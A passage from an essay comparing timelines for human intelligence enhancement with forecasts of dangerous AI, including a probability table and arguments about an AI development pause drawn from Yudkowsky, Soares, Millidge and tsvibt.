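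Yudkowsky seems to have changed his mind more about AI than about enhancement. In 2008 he thought that fallible humans could learn to build a safe AI, and that a worldwide halt to a technology usually needed an impossible degree of agreement. Now he and Soares consider today's researchers nowhere near a solution, and *Resources for Chapter 13* of If Anyone Builds It calls a long global ban on advanced AI development the only real path forward. He still expects AI to outpace human enhancement, so he wants to stop advanced AI development.

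### Forty-five years against ten

Millidge estimated that the genetic route would take 40 to 50 years. Researchers would need 15 to 30 years to develop the technology and use it widely, the children would need at least 20 years to grow up and start contributing, and they would then need some years to solve the problems. For AI, he considered ten years a long estimate.

Part of his estimate depends on scale. He imagines artificial wombs and an industry that spends a trillion dollars a year to produce ten million people at $100,000 each. A project that wanted a few hundred researchers could manage without the wombs. A participant in the *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* discussion, whose company works on gene editing, thought the technology might be five to eight years away. He or she said one obstacle was the $4 million needed for primate tests. Even on that schedule, the first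 children would be about 20 in the early 2050s.

People disagree widely about when dangerously capable AI will arrive. The table shows the chance, under different forecasts, that it arrives only after the enhanced people are ready. The calculation assumes a constant yearly chance of arrival.

| Even chance of AI within | Ready in 25 years | Ready in 35 years | Ready in 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|
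| 5 years | 3% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 10 years | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| 20 years | 42% | 30% | 21% |
| 40 years | 65% | 55% | 46% |

If there is an even chance of AI within ten years and enhanced people are 45 years away, they would arrive in time in about one case in 23. tsvibt's hopes make more sense if AI takes longer. In a comment on his overview, he guessed that humanity had up to two or three generations left before AI killed everyone. Signs from late 2026 that AI is speeding up AI research make that much time seem less likely.

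Supporters can reply that even a small chance matters when the stakes are so high. A comment on *new cause area human intelligence amplification* discusses the argument that enhancement arriving ten years sooner, when it would otherwise take 40 or 50, would meaningfully reduce the danger. In the table, if AI has an even chance of arriving within ten years, cutting the wait for enhancement from 45 years to 35 raises the chance of being in time only from 4 per cent to 9. The commenter found the argument partly convincing, but thought it more practical to work on alignment directly.

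### Enhancement and an AI pause

The table is also the best argument for a pause. If governments stopped advanced AI development for 30 years, the children would have time to grow up. A pause that nobody used would only postpone the danger, so the pause and enhancement make each other more useful. *If Anyone Builds It* says enhancement can't run alongside AI development, because even people cleverer than Einstein probably couldn't make AI safe during an arms race.

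Some people doubt that a pause in AI development would last. In the *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* discussion, one participant saw no way to stop reckless groups from building AI, even for ten or twenty years. Another feared that over several generations more countries might fall permanently under governments like North Korea's. The participant from the gene-editing company answered that one generation would be enough to produce people cleverer than anyone who has ever lived. Relying on one generation would shorten the pause, but it would mean making a very large change without first seeing how people with smaller changes turn out.

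The commenter on *new cause area human intelligence amplification* would instead build a safe AI first and use it to speed up work on enhancement. A superintelligent AI might solve in months what would take human biologists decades. But this plan requires solving alignment first, which is the problem tsvibt and Yudkowsky want the enhanced people to solve.

AI that worked only on biology would be a safer compromise, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it might help. It could shorten the laboratory work, but even if it reduced Millidge's 15 to 30 years of development to nothing, the project's first researchers would still need at least 20 years to grow up. AI could save much more time with methods for adults, if it could make any of them work.

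A different worry is that cleverer people would build dangerous AI sooner. Many of today's cleverest people already work on making AI more powerful, and they get quick feedback because they can see whether a program runs. Safety research has fewer clear tests. A general rise in intelligence could therefore speed up the dangerous work before it helped the safety work.

tsvibt answers with a reversal test, a method from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He asks whether making people less intelligent would reduce the danger. If not, and if today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then more intelligence would probably help. But the first step is doubtful here. Less intelligent people might take another century to build a dangerous AI, which would reduce the danger for anyone alive today. They might also never learn to make it safe, so the test doesn't settle much until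 people know which effect is larger.

tsvibt's better argument is that doing great good takes more understanding than doing great harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but only a surgeon knows where to cut and how to close the wound. Extra intelligence should therefore help the builders of safe AI more than it helps careless ones. He adds that cleverer laboratory leaders would find it harder to ignore the danger, though he admits that very clever people can still talk themselves into false beliefs.

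The careless builders need less understanding, however, so they may succeed before the careful ones finish. This is another reason supporters want a pause first. If the law forbids dangerous AI research while the children grow up, fewer of them can choose it as a career.

Research on enhancement could also speed up AI directly. tsvibt warns that even a partly successful brain emulation might be a major advance in AI, and Millidge thinks that anyone who fully understood the brain's methods could program them into a computer. Embryo selection has an advantage here because it works without a theory, so researchers can use it without learning how to build a mind.
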